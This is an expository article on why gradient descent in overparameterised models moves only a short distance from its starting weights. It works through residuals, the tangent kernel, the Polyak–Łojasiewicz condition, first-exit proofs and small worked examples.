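# Short learning trajectories in overparameterised models: why gradient descent stays near its starting point

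## What does it mean for a model to learn along a short path?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. A network with many more weights than training examples can often fit the examples almost perfectly while its weights stay close to where they started.

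Several proofs that training succeeds depend on the path being short. Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2021) describe the common strategy in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*. The error only needs to behave well in some region around the starting point, as long as the path is too short to leave that region. But "close" and "short" have several meanings here, and a network can move a little in one sense and a lot in another.

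### Gradient descent and gradient flow

A parametric model computes a prediction f(x; θ) from an input x and a list θ of p parameters. In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's features. In a neural network, the input passes through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to that sum. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. The number of units in a hidden layer is its width, m, and the number of layers in the network is its depth, D.

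The training data are n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, the outputs that the model ought to produce. Most of the theory measures the error by the squared loss:

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

A sum of squares cannot go below zero, so any θ that reproduces every label exactly is a global minimum, a point where the loss is as low as it gets anywhere. Gradient descent looks for such a point by the rule

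θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

where the gradient ∇L is the vector of the loss's p partial derivatives and η is the step size. If η shrinks towards zero the sequence of steps becomes a smooth curve, the gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Nobody trains a network with infinitely small steps. Theorists use the flow because its proofs are shorter, and, as Gupta and colleagues remark, the conclusions usually carry over to gradient descent once one restricts the step size.

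### More parameters than constraints

Each of the n training examples imposes one equation, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ, on the p unknown parameters. A model is overparameterised when p is greater than n. Two linear equations in three unknowns typically have a line of solutions, and n linear equations in p unknowns typically have a flat set of solutions of dimension p − n.

The set is similar for neural networks, but curved. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that the zero-loss parameters generically form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. The parameters that fit a single example form a surface of dimension p − 1, and each further example typically removes one more dimension. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, and "generically" means that one may first have to change the labels by an arbitrarily small amount. The surface may also be empty,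 since counting parameters does not prove that a fit exists. Cooper showed that separately, by a construction using networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units.

*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates the result for networks with b outputs per example. Fitting n examples then means satisfying bn equations, and the solution surface of a network with p parameters has dimension p − bn. With a million parameters and a thousand examples, the dimension is 999,000 for one output and 990,000 for ten.

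It is less clear whether the largest networks are overparameterised in this sense. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, point out that models with billions or trillions of parameters often train on datasets that impose a comparable number of constraints. Such a model may look overparameterised early in training even though no choice of parameters fits the data exactly.

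When a problem has a surface of solutions, some near the starting point and some arbitrarily far away, the distance from the start to the solution depends on both the problem and which solution the algorithm reaches. If there were only one solution, the problem alone would determine that distance.

### Residual, Jacobian and tangent kernel matrix

The residual r is the vector of differences between the model's outputs on the n training examples and their labels, and r₀ is its value at the start of training. The squared loss is ½‖r‖², where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The Jacobian J is the n × p matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the p parameters, so its i-th row gives the rate at which the i-th prediction changes with each parameter.

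By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr. Under gradient flow the weights therefore move at velocity −Jᵀr, the outputs move at J times that velocity, and

dr/dt = −J Jᵀ r

The n × n matrix J Jᵀ is the tangent kernel matrix. Its (i, j) entry is the inner product of the rows of J for examples i and j. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets a large entry as a sign that the two examples are similar, so a step that changes the prediction on one will tend to change the other in a related way. If the matrix stayed fixed, the part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would shrink like e^(−λt), so the model would learn faster along eigenvectors with larger λ and not at all where λ = 0. J Jᵀ has rank at most p, so a model with fewer parameters than examples always has at least one direction of error that it cannot correct.

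In linear regression J is the data matrix, which is constant, but in a neural network J depends on θ and changes during training. If the weights stay near their starting values, J may stay near its starting value too, and the error may still decay exponentially, as it does in linear regression.

### Four measurements of movement

The displacement is the straight-line distance ‖θ − θ₀‖ between the starting weights and the current ones. The path length is the sum of the lengths of all the steps, Σₖ ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖, or for gradient flow the integral of ‖∇L‖ over time. By the triangle inequality, the path length is never less than the displacement, and it can be much more if the path bends or doubles back. The relative displacement is the displacement divided by ‖θ₀‖, the norm of the starting weights. The movement of a single weight is |θⱼ − θⱼ(0)|. If all p weights move by the same amount δ, the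 displacement is δ√p, so changing a million weights by 0.01 each gives a displacement of 10.

Recent empirical papers distinguish the length of a path from the net change between its endpoints. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) reports the distance between copies of a model's weights saved 1,000 steps apart, late in training, and warns that this is the net change, not the length of the path between them. A large value may reflect steady progress, random jitter or both. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) uses tortuosity, the ratio of path length to displacement, for a network's internal representations of data rather than its weights. A ratio near one means a nearly direct route. The same paper notes that measured path length depends on how often the model is saved. Infrequent saves miss turns in the path, so they can make it look shorter but never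 longer.

### One data point, by hand

Suppose there is a single training example with label y = 10, and a linear model whose p features all equal 1/√p:

f(θ) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_p)/√p

Start with every weight at zero. The prediction is 0 and the residual is −10. The Jacobian is a single row of p entries, each 1/√p, so the tangent kernel "matrix" is the number p × (1/p) = 1. Under gradient flow the residual equation becomes dr/dt = −r, with solution r(t) = −10e^(−t), and the number of parameters has dropped out of it. Each weight follows

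θⱼ(t) = (10/√p)(1 − e^(−t))

and ends at 10/√p. The displacement at the end is √p × 10/√p = 10, whatever p is. All the weights rise in step along a straight line, so the path length is 10 as well.

Relative displacement is undefined when the weights start at zero, because the starting norm is zero. For comparison, we can use a common practice mentioned in *Fit without fear* (2021), which is to draw each starting weight from a standard normal distribution. A vector of p such weights has norm close to √p.

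| Parameters p | Displacement | Change in each weight | Typical random starting norm | Displacement ÷ that norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Starting from those random weights would change little. The initial prediction would be the sum of p standard normal numbers divided by √p, which is a standard normal number for every p. The displacement would be |10 − f(θ₀)|, or 9.3 if the initial prediction were 0.7.

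The weights of the larger model "barely move" in the sense that each weight changes little and the displacement is a small share of the starting norm. The displacement itself is still 10 in every row, because the features are scaled by 1/√p. Explaining how width produces a similar effect in real networks takes a longer argument.

The example also shows that path length can exceed displacement. With step size η = 1, gradient descent reaches the solution in one step of length 10. With η = 1.5, it overshoots to a distance of 15 from the start, then moves back to 7.5, out to 11.25, and so on. The step lengths of 15, 7.5, 3.75 and so on sum to 30, while the displacement is still 10.

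Setting the first weight to 10√p and leaving the others at zero also fits the example perfectly, but gradient descent from zero never ends at this solution. It is a distance of 100 from the start for p = 100 and 10,000 for p = 1,000,000.

### Why linear regression ends at the nearest solution

Put the features of the n examples into the rows of a matrix X, so that the model's outputs are Xθ, and suppose that no row is a combination of the others. Here J = X throughout, and the gradient is

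∇L(θ) = Xᵀr = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ

which is a combination of the data rows, with the residuals as coefficients. The set of all such combinations is the row space of X, an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional parameter space. Every gradient lies in it, so every step does, and so does the total displacement.

The steps also reach a solution, as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) show for the linear case in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* before treating the nonlinear one. Each step multiplies the residual by the matrix I − ηXXᵀ. If the step size η is at most 1/‖X‖², where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of X, each step shrinks the residual by at least a constant factor, so the loss goes to zero geometrically.

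Let θ∞ be the limit and let θ′ be any other solution. Both fit the data, so X(θ′ − θ∞) = 0, which means that θ′ − θ∞ is perpendicular to every row of X. But θ∞ − θ₀ lies in the row space. The two differences meet at a right angle, and Pythagoras gives

‖θ′ − θ₀‖² = ‖θ∞ − θ₀‖² + ‖θ′ − θ∞‖²

Every other solution is therefore farther from the start than θ∞. Gradient descent reaches the nearest solution without any explicit penalty on distance, because it cannot move in directions that would add distance without changing the fit. In the one-example model, the row space is the line along which all weights are equal, so gradient descent adds the same amount to every weight from any start. Starting from zero, it cannot reach the solution in which only the first weight is nonzero.

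Oymak (2019), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Optimization with Applications to Neural Nets*, writes the endpoint as the sum of θ† = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the solution of smallest norm, and the part of θ₀ perpendicular to the row space. He gives the distance travelled as ‖θ†‖. This is exact when θ₀ has no component in the row space, for example when training starts at zero. Otherwise, that component must be subtracted from θ† before taking the norm. Training does not change the perpendicular part of θ₀, which *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes as the component not "seen" by the data. In the one-example model with a million weights, this part lies in a subspace of 999,999 dimensions.

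Gradient descent can follow a curved path to the solution nearest its starting point. With more than one example, the parts of the residual usually shrink at different speeds, which bends the path. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that the path's length is at most the straight-line distance from start to end multiplied by a factor that depends on the conditioning of X.

### The puzzle for neural networks

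Linear regression has a convex loss, meaning that a straight line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Gradient descent with a suitable step size cannot get stuck short of the global minimum of such a loss. A neural network's loss is generally not convex, and gradient descent can get stuck even when the network has only two weights.

Having more parameters than examples does not by itself guarantee that gradient descent reaches zero loss. Consider the model f(θ) = θ₁θ₂, a chain of two one-unit layers without activation functions, trained on one example with label 1. It is overparameterised, with p = 2 parameters and n = 1 example, and its solutions form the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives the prediction 1.5625 and a positive loss, so the loss is not convex. At the origin the gradient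 is zero while the loss is ½, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. Gradient flow from any point with θ₁ = −θ₂ converges to the origin along a straight line.

The loss is not convex even close to a solution, so the classical theory does not apply there either. Liu and colleagues show why. The minimisers of a convex function always form a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. But the solutions form a curved surface, which is not convex in any neighbourhood, however small.

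No general theorem guarantees that gradient descent will reach a global minimum. Many non-convex problems are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for solving them in general. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) observes that most guarantees for gradient methods therefore extend only to reaching a point where the gradient is small, such as the origin in the two-weight example. Yet *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) notes that gradient descent has often found global minimisers of the training loss in practice. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) still count the reason among the "core mysteries of deep learning theory".

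Furman and colleagues warn against explanations that would imply more than is true. A parity function indicates whether the number of ones among some chosen bits of the input is odd. Neural networks of modest size can compute any parity function, but gradient descent cannot learn an unknown one in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. This limit applies to the error over all possible inputs. A network may fit a fixed list of n parity labels perfectly and still have learned nothing about parity, so the result does not rule out a theorem that training always fits the training examples.

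*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) proves one such theorem for networks with a single hidden layer, and a computer has checked the proof line by line. If the infinite-width tangent kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue and the network is wide enough, then with high probability over the random start the residual decays exponentially under gradient flow, and each hidden unit's weights move by an amount of order 1/√m. For 16 training examples, however, the theorem's explicit conditions require more than 10¹⁵ hidden units, far more than any network used in practice has. Ordinary networks fit their data at far smaller widths, on losses that come with no general guarantee. This leaves open why training finds a global minimum at all, and why it finds one so close to where it began.

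## Why is the length of the path bounded?

Each small step of gradient descent reduces the error, and training starts with only a fixed amount of error to remove. If the error falls by at least some minimum amount per unit of distance, the path can be no longer than the starting error divided by that minimum. It is harder to show that the minimum stays above zero along the whole path, which isn't known in advance.

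### The calculation for squared loss

Under gradient flow on ½‖r‖², the weights move at velocity −Jᵀr, so their speed is ‖Jᵀr‖. The loss falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖², because any gradient flow lowers its loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. The derivative of ½‖r‖² is also ‖r‖ times the derivative of ‖r‖, which gives

d‖r‖/dt = −‖Jᵀr‖² / ‖r‖

The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. Suppose that the n singular values of J never fall below a positive number α along the path. Then Jᵀ stretches every residual by a factor of at least α, so ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ α‖r‖. Applying this to one of the two factors of ‖Jᵀr‖ above gives

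d‖r‖/dt ≤ −α‖Jᵀr‖

The right-hand side is −α times the speed of the weights. Integrating from the start to time t gives

‖r(t)‖ + α × (path length up to t) ≤ ‖r₀‖

The first term cannot be negative, so the path length is at most ‖r₀‖/α, however long training lasts. In the one-example linear model that started with a residual of −10, α was 1, so the bound is 10, which is exactly the distance the weights travelled.

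Bounding the speed and the residual separately gives a looser bound on the path length. The speed is at most β‖r‖, where β is an upper bound on the singular values, and the residual decays at least as fast as ‖r₀‖e^(−α²t). Integrating the resulting bound on the speed over time gives a path length of at most β‖r₀‖/α². If the singular values range from 1 to 100, this is a hundred times the earlier bound. It is looser because it combines the fastest possible movement with the slowest possible decay, and the two cannot occur together. The weights move fast relative to the size of the residual only when the residual lies in directions that J stretches a lot, and the residual in those directions also shrinks fast.

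The bound on length also ensures that the weights converge, because a path of finite length must approach a limit. A falling loss alone would not ensure this. For example, gradient flow on the loss e^(−θ) drives the loss to zero while θ grows without bound. Because the residual is zero at the limit of the bounded path, the argument also proves that a solution exists, which does not follow from merely having more parameters than training examples.

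### Other losses

The calculation for squared loss relied on the gradient staying large while the loss was large. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition states this property for a general loss. Write ℒ for the excess of the loss over its minimum, and ℒ₀ for the excess at the start. The condition is that, for some μ > 0,

‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μℒ

Under gradient flow ℒ falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so its square root obeys

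d√ℒ/dt = −‖∇L‖² / (2√ℒ) ≤ −√(μ/2) ‖∇L‖

Here ‖∇L‖ is again the speed of the weights. Integrating gives a path length of at most √(2ℒ₀/μ).

*Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) uses nearly the same calculation to prove that the excess loss at any point is at least μ/2 times the squared distance to the nearest minimiser. The proof relies on the fact that the sum of √ℒ and √(μ/2) times the displacement never increases along the flow. The result implies that some minimiser lies within √(2ℒ₀/μ) of the start, the same radius as the bound on the path.

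For squared loss with a minimum of zero, the inequality ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ α‖r‖ is the PL condition with μ = α², and √(2ℒ₀/μ) reduces to ‖r₀‖/α. An exercise in Chewi's notes covers a wider family of losses. Suppose the loss is strongly convex in the model's outputs, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction at least as much as a parabola with second derivative c > 0. Suppose also that J has singular values of at least α everywhere and that the weights can produce every possible list of outputs. Then the loss as a function of the weights satisfies the PL condition with μ = cα², even though it may have many minimisers and may not be convex.

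The bound is useful only when μ is not too small. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) recall Francis Bach's 2015 objection that the constant may be so small that the guaranteed convergence speed is useless over any reasonable number of steps. Path length is less sensitive to μ than speed is, since it depends on 1/√μ, but a μ ten thousand times smaller still makes the bound a hundred times larger. They also note that the condition can be hard to verify. The sum of two functions that satisfy it may not satisfy it, so checking the error on each example separately does not establish the condition for the total loss. For overparameterised models, a lower bound on the Jacobian's singular values avoids this problem because it covers all the examples at once.

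### An idea from 1963

The PL condition is much older than the theory of wide networks. According to Karimi and colleagues, it appeared in print at least three times in 1963, in Russian, French and German. Boris Polyak gave it as one assumption under which gradient descent converges geometrically. Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved that every real-analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near every point) satisfies an inequality of this kind near each of its critical points, though possibly with a different exponent. T. Leżański used such a condition to prove geometric convergence in Banach spaces, which can be infinite-dimensional.

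The name dates from 2016, when Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt were looking for the assumption that gave the simplest proof of geometric convergence for linear least squares. They first called it "strong invexity", then found that that term was already in use and that the condition had been published half a century earlier.

Polyak proved that the loss converges and that the weights converge geometrically to a particular solution, which need not be the one nearest the starting point. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) includes a modern version of this result, in which the condition also guarantees that a minimum exists, though not that it is unique.

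These results assume that the condition holds everywhere, which would make every point with zero gradient a global minimum. But ordinary neural networks have zero-gradient points that are not global minima. One is the origin in the two-weight model f(θ) = θ₁θ₂, where no positive μ can satisfy the inequality. Any proof for such a model has to require the condition only within a region and then show that training stays inside it.

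### Why the argument is not circular

The path is short because J has no small singular values along it, which in turn holds because the path is too short to reach a point where J has one. A first-exit argument avoids this apparent circularity by considering the earliest time at which either property could fail.

Let σ₀ be the smallest singular value of J at the starting weights, and assume σ₀ > 0. Let K be a Lipschitz constant for J in the spectral norm (the largest singular value), so that moving the weights by a distance s changes J by at most Ks in that norm. The argument has five steps.

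1. A change in J of a given size cannot shift any singular value by more than that size. Within a distance σ₀/(2K) of the start, J therefore changes by at most σ₀/2, and its smallest singular value is still at least σ₀/2. Call this region the safe ball.
2. Suppose that the weights eventually leave the safe ball. Gradient flow traces a continuous curve, so there is a first time T at which the weights reach the boundary.
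3. Until T the weights are in the safe ball, so the path-length bound applies with α = σ₀/2. The length up to T is at most 2(‖r₀‖ − ‖r(T)‖)/σ₀. Gradient flow never reaches zero error in finite time unless it starts there, so this is strictly less than 2‖r₀‖/σ₀.
4. To reach the boundary, the weights must travel at least the radius, σ₀/(2K).
5. If 2‖r₀‖/σ₀ ≤ σ₀/(2K), steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. There is no such T, and the weights stay in the safe ball for ever.

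Rearranged, the condition in the last step is

4K‖r₀‖ ≤ σ₀²

Step 3 uses the bound only before T, when the weights are in the safe ball by the definition of T. Once the argument rules out an exit, the bound applies for all time. The path length is at most 2‖r₀‖/σ₀, and the residual decays exponentially to zero.

The 4 comes from letting the smallest singular value fall by at most half of σ₀. If it may fall by a fraction c of σ₀ instead, the condition becomes K‖r₀‖ ≤ c(1 − c)σ₀². A larger c gives a bigger ball but a smaller lower bound on the singular value inside it. The right-hand side is largest at c = ½, where it equals σ₀²/4.

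Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, state the result as a theorem with a strict inequality, and credit the abstract approach to Oymak and Soltanolkotabi and to Chizat and colleagues. They add that the weights also stay near those of the model's linear approximation around its starting point. *Convergence Guarantees of Overparametrized Wide Deep Inverse Prior* (2023) uses the same safe radius, then shows that a randomly initialised two-layer network meets the condition with high probability.

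The condition is easier to satisfy when the initial error is small, when the Jacobian starts with large singular values, or when it changes slowly. Having more weights than examples allows σ₀ to be positive but does not guarantee that it is large. For the two-layer networks that Bartlett and colleagues analyse, K shrinks as the network gets wider while σ₀ keeps its order of magnitude, so a wide enough network satisfies the condition.

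### Three starts in a model with two weights

The condition can be checked by hand for the model f(θ) = θ₁θ₂ with label 1. The Jacobian is the single row (θ₂, θ₁), and its only singular value is √(θ₁² + θ₂²), the distance of the weights from the origin. Moving the weights a distance s changes this row by exactly s, so K = 1. The condition is therefore 4|θ₁θ₂ − 1| ≤ θ₁² + θ₂², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the starting weights.

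| Start | ‖r₀‖ | σ₀ | Safe radius, σ₀/(2K) | Length bound, 2‖r₀‖/σ₀ | Condition | What gradient flow does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 4 ≤ 5, holds | Fits the label after moving 0.49 |
| (½, ½) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 2.12 | 3 ≤ 0.5, fails | Fits the label after moving 0.71 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 8 ≤ 2, fails | Approaches the origin and never fits |

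When the weights start at (2, 1), the bound keeps their path shorter than the safe radius, so they cannot move farther than that radius from the start. The origin, where training could get stuck, is 2.24 from the start. The flow ends near (1.82, 0.55), where the product of the weights is 1.

Starting from (½, ½), the weights leave the safe ball but still reach a solution at (1, 1). Moving away from the origin makes the Jacobian larger, so the conditions for convergence improve during training. The first-exit argument doesn't account for this because it assumes that every movement shrinks the Jacobian as much as K allows.

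That worst case does occur when training starts at (1, −1). The weights move straight toward the origin, and the singular value falls by one unit for every unit of distance. The weights and the singular value reach zero together, where the prediction is 0 instead of 1. So when the condition fails, we can't tell from the argument which of the two outcomes will occur.

### Steps of finite size

Gradient descent moves in discrete steps, which creates two problems that gradient flow does not have. A step can overshoot and increase the error. It can also cross the boundary of a ball without landing on it, so there may be no first moment of contact. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a theorem that handles both problems.

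They assume that every singular value of J lies between α and β throughout the ball of radius 4‖r₀‖/α around the start. They also need J to vary in a controlled way within that ball, and offer two alternatives:

- Any two Jacobians in the ball differ by at most α²/(2β), and the step size η is at most 1/(2β²).
- J has Lipschitz constant K in the ball, and η is at most 1/(2β²) multiplied by the smaller of 1 and α²/(K‖r₀‖).

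Under either alternative, the following holds after every step k:

‖rₖ‖² ≤ (1 − ηα²/2)ᵏ ‖r₀‖²

(α/4) ‖θₖ − θ₀‖ + ‖rₖ‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖

The sum of the lengths of all the steps is also at most 4‖r₀‖/α.

The first inequality gives the geometric rate of convergence. With the largest step size that the first alternative allows, each step multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − α²/(4β²). If β is ten times α, this factor is 1 − 1/400, and about 3,700 steps are enough to cut the residual to a hundredth of its starting size. If β is a hundred times α, about a hundred times as many steps are enough. The bound on path length is the same in both cases if α and ‖r₀‖ are the same.

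The second inequality limits how far the weights can be from the start according to how much the residual has fallen. When the residual is still 90% of its original size, the weights can have moved at most a tenth of the full radius. The same reasoning, applied from a later step, bounds the distance still to be travelled. Once the residual is down to 1% of its original size, all the remaining steps together cover at most 0.04‖r₀‖/α.

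The proof follows the continuous one, with allowances for the jumps. A step changes the residual exactly as follows:

rₖ₊₁ = (I − η J̄ Jᵀ) rₖ

Here J is the Jacobian at the current weights and J̄ is its average along the segment from the current weights to the next ones. If J̄ were equal to J, the product would be the tangent kernel matrix and a small step would be sure to shrink the residual. The assumptions on how J varies keep J̄ close enough to J that at least half of this effect survives. The limit on the step size controls the overshoot, and the combined result is

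‖rₖ₊₁‖² ≤ ‖rₖ‖² − ½η‖Jᵀrₖ‖²

Taking square roots and using ‖Jᵀrₖ‖ ≥ α‖rₖ‖ gives

‖rₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖rₖ‖ − (α/4) × η‖Jᵀrₖ‖

Each step has length η‖Jᵀrₖ‖, so the residual plus α/4 times the distance travelled so far never increases. This gives both the trade-off and the path-length bound.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi then show by induction that no step leaves the ball. If the trade-off has held up to step k, the weights are still at least 4‖rₖ‖/α from the boundary. The next step has length at most ηβ‖rₖ‖, which is no more than ‖rₖ‖/(2β). Since β is at least α, the step is too short to leave the ball, and the assumptions still apply at the new weights.

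The bound is 4 times the one for gradient flow because gradient descent takes finite steps. One factor of 2 allows for the change in J during a step, and the other allows for overshoot. Smaller steps can bring the total factor arbitrarily close to 1, but the guaranteed convergence is then slower.

Unlike the first-exit argument, the theorem assumes the lower bound α throughout the ball, so a large K only forces smaller steps. If the lower bound has to come from σ₀ and K, as it did for the flow, then α = σ₀/2 and the ball of radius 8‖r₀‖/σ₀ must fit inside the safe ball. That requires 16K‖r₀‖ ≤ σ₀², which is four times as strict as the condition for the flow. The two-weight model meets this condition when it starts at (2, 0.6), where 16K‖r₀‖ is 3.2 and σ₀² is 4.36. The theorem then allows steps of up to about 0.06 and bounds the path length by 0.77, though the weights move only about 0.1.

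### How close can a solution be?

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also prove a lower bound, because the upper bound would mean little if solutions typically lay far closer to the start than the radius it allows. If the singular values of J are at most β, then moving the weights by a distance s changes the vector of training outputs by at most βs. Fitting the labels requires the outputs to change by ‖r₀‖, so every solution is at least ‖r₀‖/β from the start, regardless of the algorithm used to find it.

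The more general form of the lower bound holds at every point of the region, solution or not:

‖r‖ + β‖θ − θ₀‖ ≥ ‖r₀‖

Together with the upper bound for small steps, this confines the displacement at any given misfit to a narrow range, between (‖r₀‖ − ‖r‖)/β and, very nearly, (‖r₀‖ − ‖r‖)/α. For the start at (2, 0.6), β is about 2.85 in the theorem's ball, so the nearest solution is at least 0.07 away.

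Linear regression can reach either end of the range. Suppose two examples have perpendicular input vectors of lengths 1 and 10, and all weights start at zero. Then α = 1 and β = 10. If the labels are 10 and 0, all the initial error is on the example with the short input, and the weights must move a distance of 10, which is ‖r₀‖/α. If the labels are 0 and 10, the error is on the example with the long input, and the weights only need to move a distance of 1, which is ‖r₀‖/β. The initial misfit has size 10 in both cases and differs only in direction, so no formula that uses only ‖r₀‖, α and β can narrow the range. The ratio β/α also limits how much longer the path can be than the distance to the nearest solution.

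The upper end, ‖r₀‖/α, increases as the dataset grows. With independent samples, the initial misfit grows roughly as √n, and adding a row to J either lowers its smallest singular value or leaves it unchanged. The theorem's conditions on the Jacobian must therefore hold over a wider region. The lower end, ‖r₀‖/β, may increase or decrease, because an extra row can raise the largest singular value as well as the misfit.

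Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also give a version for general losses. Suppose that the minimum loss is zero and that, in the ball of radius √(8L(θ₀)/μ) around the start, the PL condition holds and the gradient changes by at most S times the distance moved. Gradient descent with a step size η of at most 1/S then multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ at each step, and its total path length is at most √(8L(θ₀)/μ), twice the bound for gradient flow. Every solution is at least √(2L(θ₀)/S) from the start, because the gradient is zero at a solution and the loss at distance d from it is therefore at most Sd²/2. For some losses the nearest solution is as far away as √(2L(θ₀)/μ), so the radius in the theorem is at most twice what is necessary in general.

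### Good geometry in a ball

To prove that training converges, it is therefore enough to study the loss in one ball whose radius can be computed from quantities near the start. Bad local minima, flat regions or points where the Jacobian vanishes may exist outside the ball, but they don't affect the proof. In the two-weight model, the origin rules out any theorem that covers all starting points, but the first-exit argument still guarantees that training succeeds from (2, 1).

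For a few networks, the singular values of the Jacobian J have a positive lower bound that holds for all weights, so the convergence proof does not need to keep the weights inside a ball around the starting point. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi describe one with a single hidden layer, fixed output weights of total norm 1, and an activation function whose slope is always at least γ > 0. If there are no more examples than input dimensions and the inputs are linearly independent, every singular value of J is at least γ times the smallest singular value of the data matrix, for any weights and any number of hidden units. Gradient descent then converges from any starting point, given a small enough step size. Linear regression could also fit such data exactly, so the theorem covers only problems that can be solved without a network. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi acknowledge a "huge gap" between this result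 and practical use.

Larger datasets need the local argument. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) describes the usual case, in which a network's squared loss may not satisfy the PL condition globally but does in a ball around the random starting weights, provided the network is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. Earlier work used this to prove convergence for training with gradients computed from small batches of examples. The 2025 paper applies it to Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with continual random noise, but only over a finite period. Noise can move the weights without reducing the loss, so the initial error no longer limits how far they can go.

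Karimi and colleagues recount that the first local results for networks assumed large widths, squared loss and an exact fit to the data. Later papers relaxed each assumption.

### Conditions on the trajectory alone

The inequality ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ α‖r‖ may not need to hold even throughout a ball. The path-length calculation used it only at the points the weights pass through, and only for the residual at each of those points. In the regression with inputs of length 1 and 10, when all the error belongs to the long input, the ratio ‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖ is 10 throughout training. Using this ratio instead of the smallest singular value, α, lowers the path-length bound from 10 to 1, which is the exact length.

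Two papers from 2026 impose conditions of this narrower kind. *Trajectory-Restricted Optimization Conditions and Geometry-Aware Linear Convergence* (Chaudhry, Monod and Yano, 2026) requires the PL condition and two related ones only on the parts of the space that the algorithm visits. The standard proofs of geometric convergence still apply, and the rate depends on the geometry of those parts rather than on the worst geometry anywhere in the space.

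Chaudhry and colleagues apply their results to statistical methods such as the LASSO, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Once the algorithm has determined which coefficients are nonzero, it works within a smaller problem that may be much better conditioned than the full one, and they derive the faster convergence rate that results. They do not cover neural networks, which have no comparable structure that identifies in advance the region training will enter.

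*One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) assumes the PL condition only at the parameter values that training visits. If every update also lowers the objective by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient norm, the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks geometrically. This kind of assumption can hardly be made weaker, since it places no condition on points that training does not visit.

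The weaker assumption, which concerns only the trajectory, is also harder to use for prediction. Given a bound on how fast J changes near the start, one can check 4K‖r₀‖ ≤ σ₀² before training, but a condition on the trajectory can be checked only after the run, unless a separate argument shows where the weights will go. It can explain why a completed run converged when the ball condition was far from holding, as with the start at (½, ½). Guaranteeing convergence in advance still requires a region that the weights provably cannot leave.

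## How much longer is the path than the straight line?

Even a short path can be indirect. The path ratio measures this by dividing the path's length by the distance from the starting weights to the nearest solution. It is never less than 1, and it is higher when the path bends or ends at a solution farther away than the nearest one. Tortuosity, which divides path length by displacement, measures only the bending.

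In the two-weight model f(θ) = θ₁θ₂ with label 1, gradient flow from (2, 1) curves slightly and ends at (1.817, 0.550), which is slightly farther away than the nearest solution, (1.867, 0.536). The path is 0.486 long and the nearest solution is 0.483 away, so the path is about 1.006 times as long as the straight line to that solution.

For squared loss, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bounds limit the ratio of path length to straight-line distance. With small enough steps, the path is no longer than ‖r₀‖/α, and every solution is at least ‖r₀‖/β from the start, so the ratio is at most β/α. Their main theorem allows larger steps, which raise the limit to 4β/α. In the two-weight example, the only singular value of J stays between 1.90 and 2.24, so the ratio is at most 1.18.

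### From κ to √κ

For other losses, suppose the PL condition holds with constant μ and the gradient changes by at most S times the distance moved. The condition number is then κ = S/μ. In linear regression, the curvatures of the loss are the squared singular values of the data matrix, so κ = (β/α)². The bound of β/α on the path ratio is therefore √κ.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi gave a much weaker corresponding bound under the PL condition, a ratio of at most 2κ. For κ = 10,000, their bound is 20,000, while the bound for linear regression is 100.

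Gupta and colleagues removed the discrepancy with a better conversion from loss to distance. Gradient flow under the PL condition has a path length of at most √(2ℒ₀/μ), and the initial excess loss ℒ₀ is at most SD²/2, where D is the distance to the nearest minimiser, so the path length is at most √κ × D. For gradient descent with step sizes of at most 1/S, the same substitution gives a bound of 2√κ × D.

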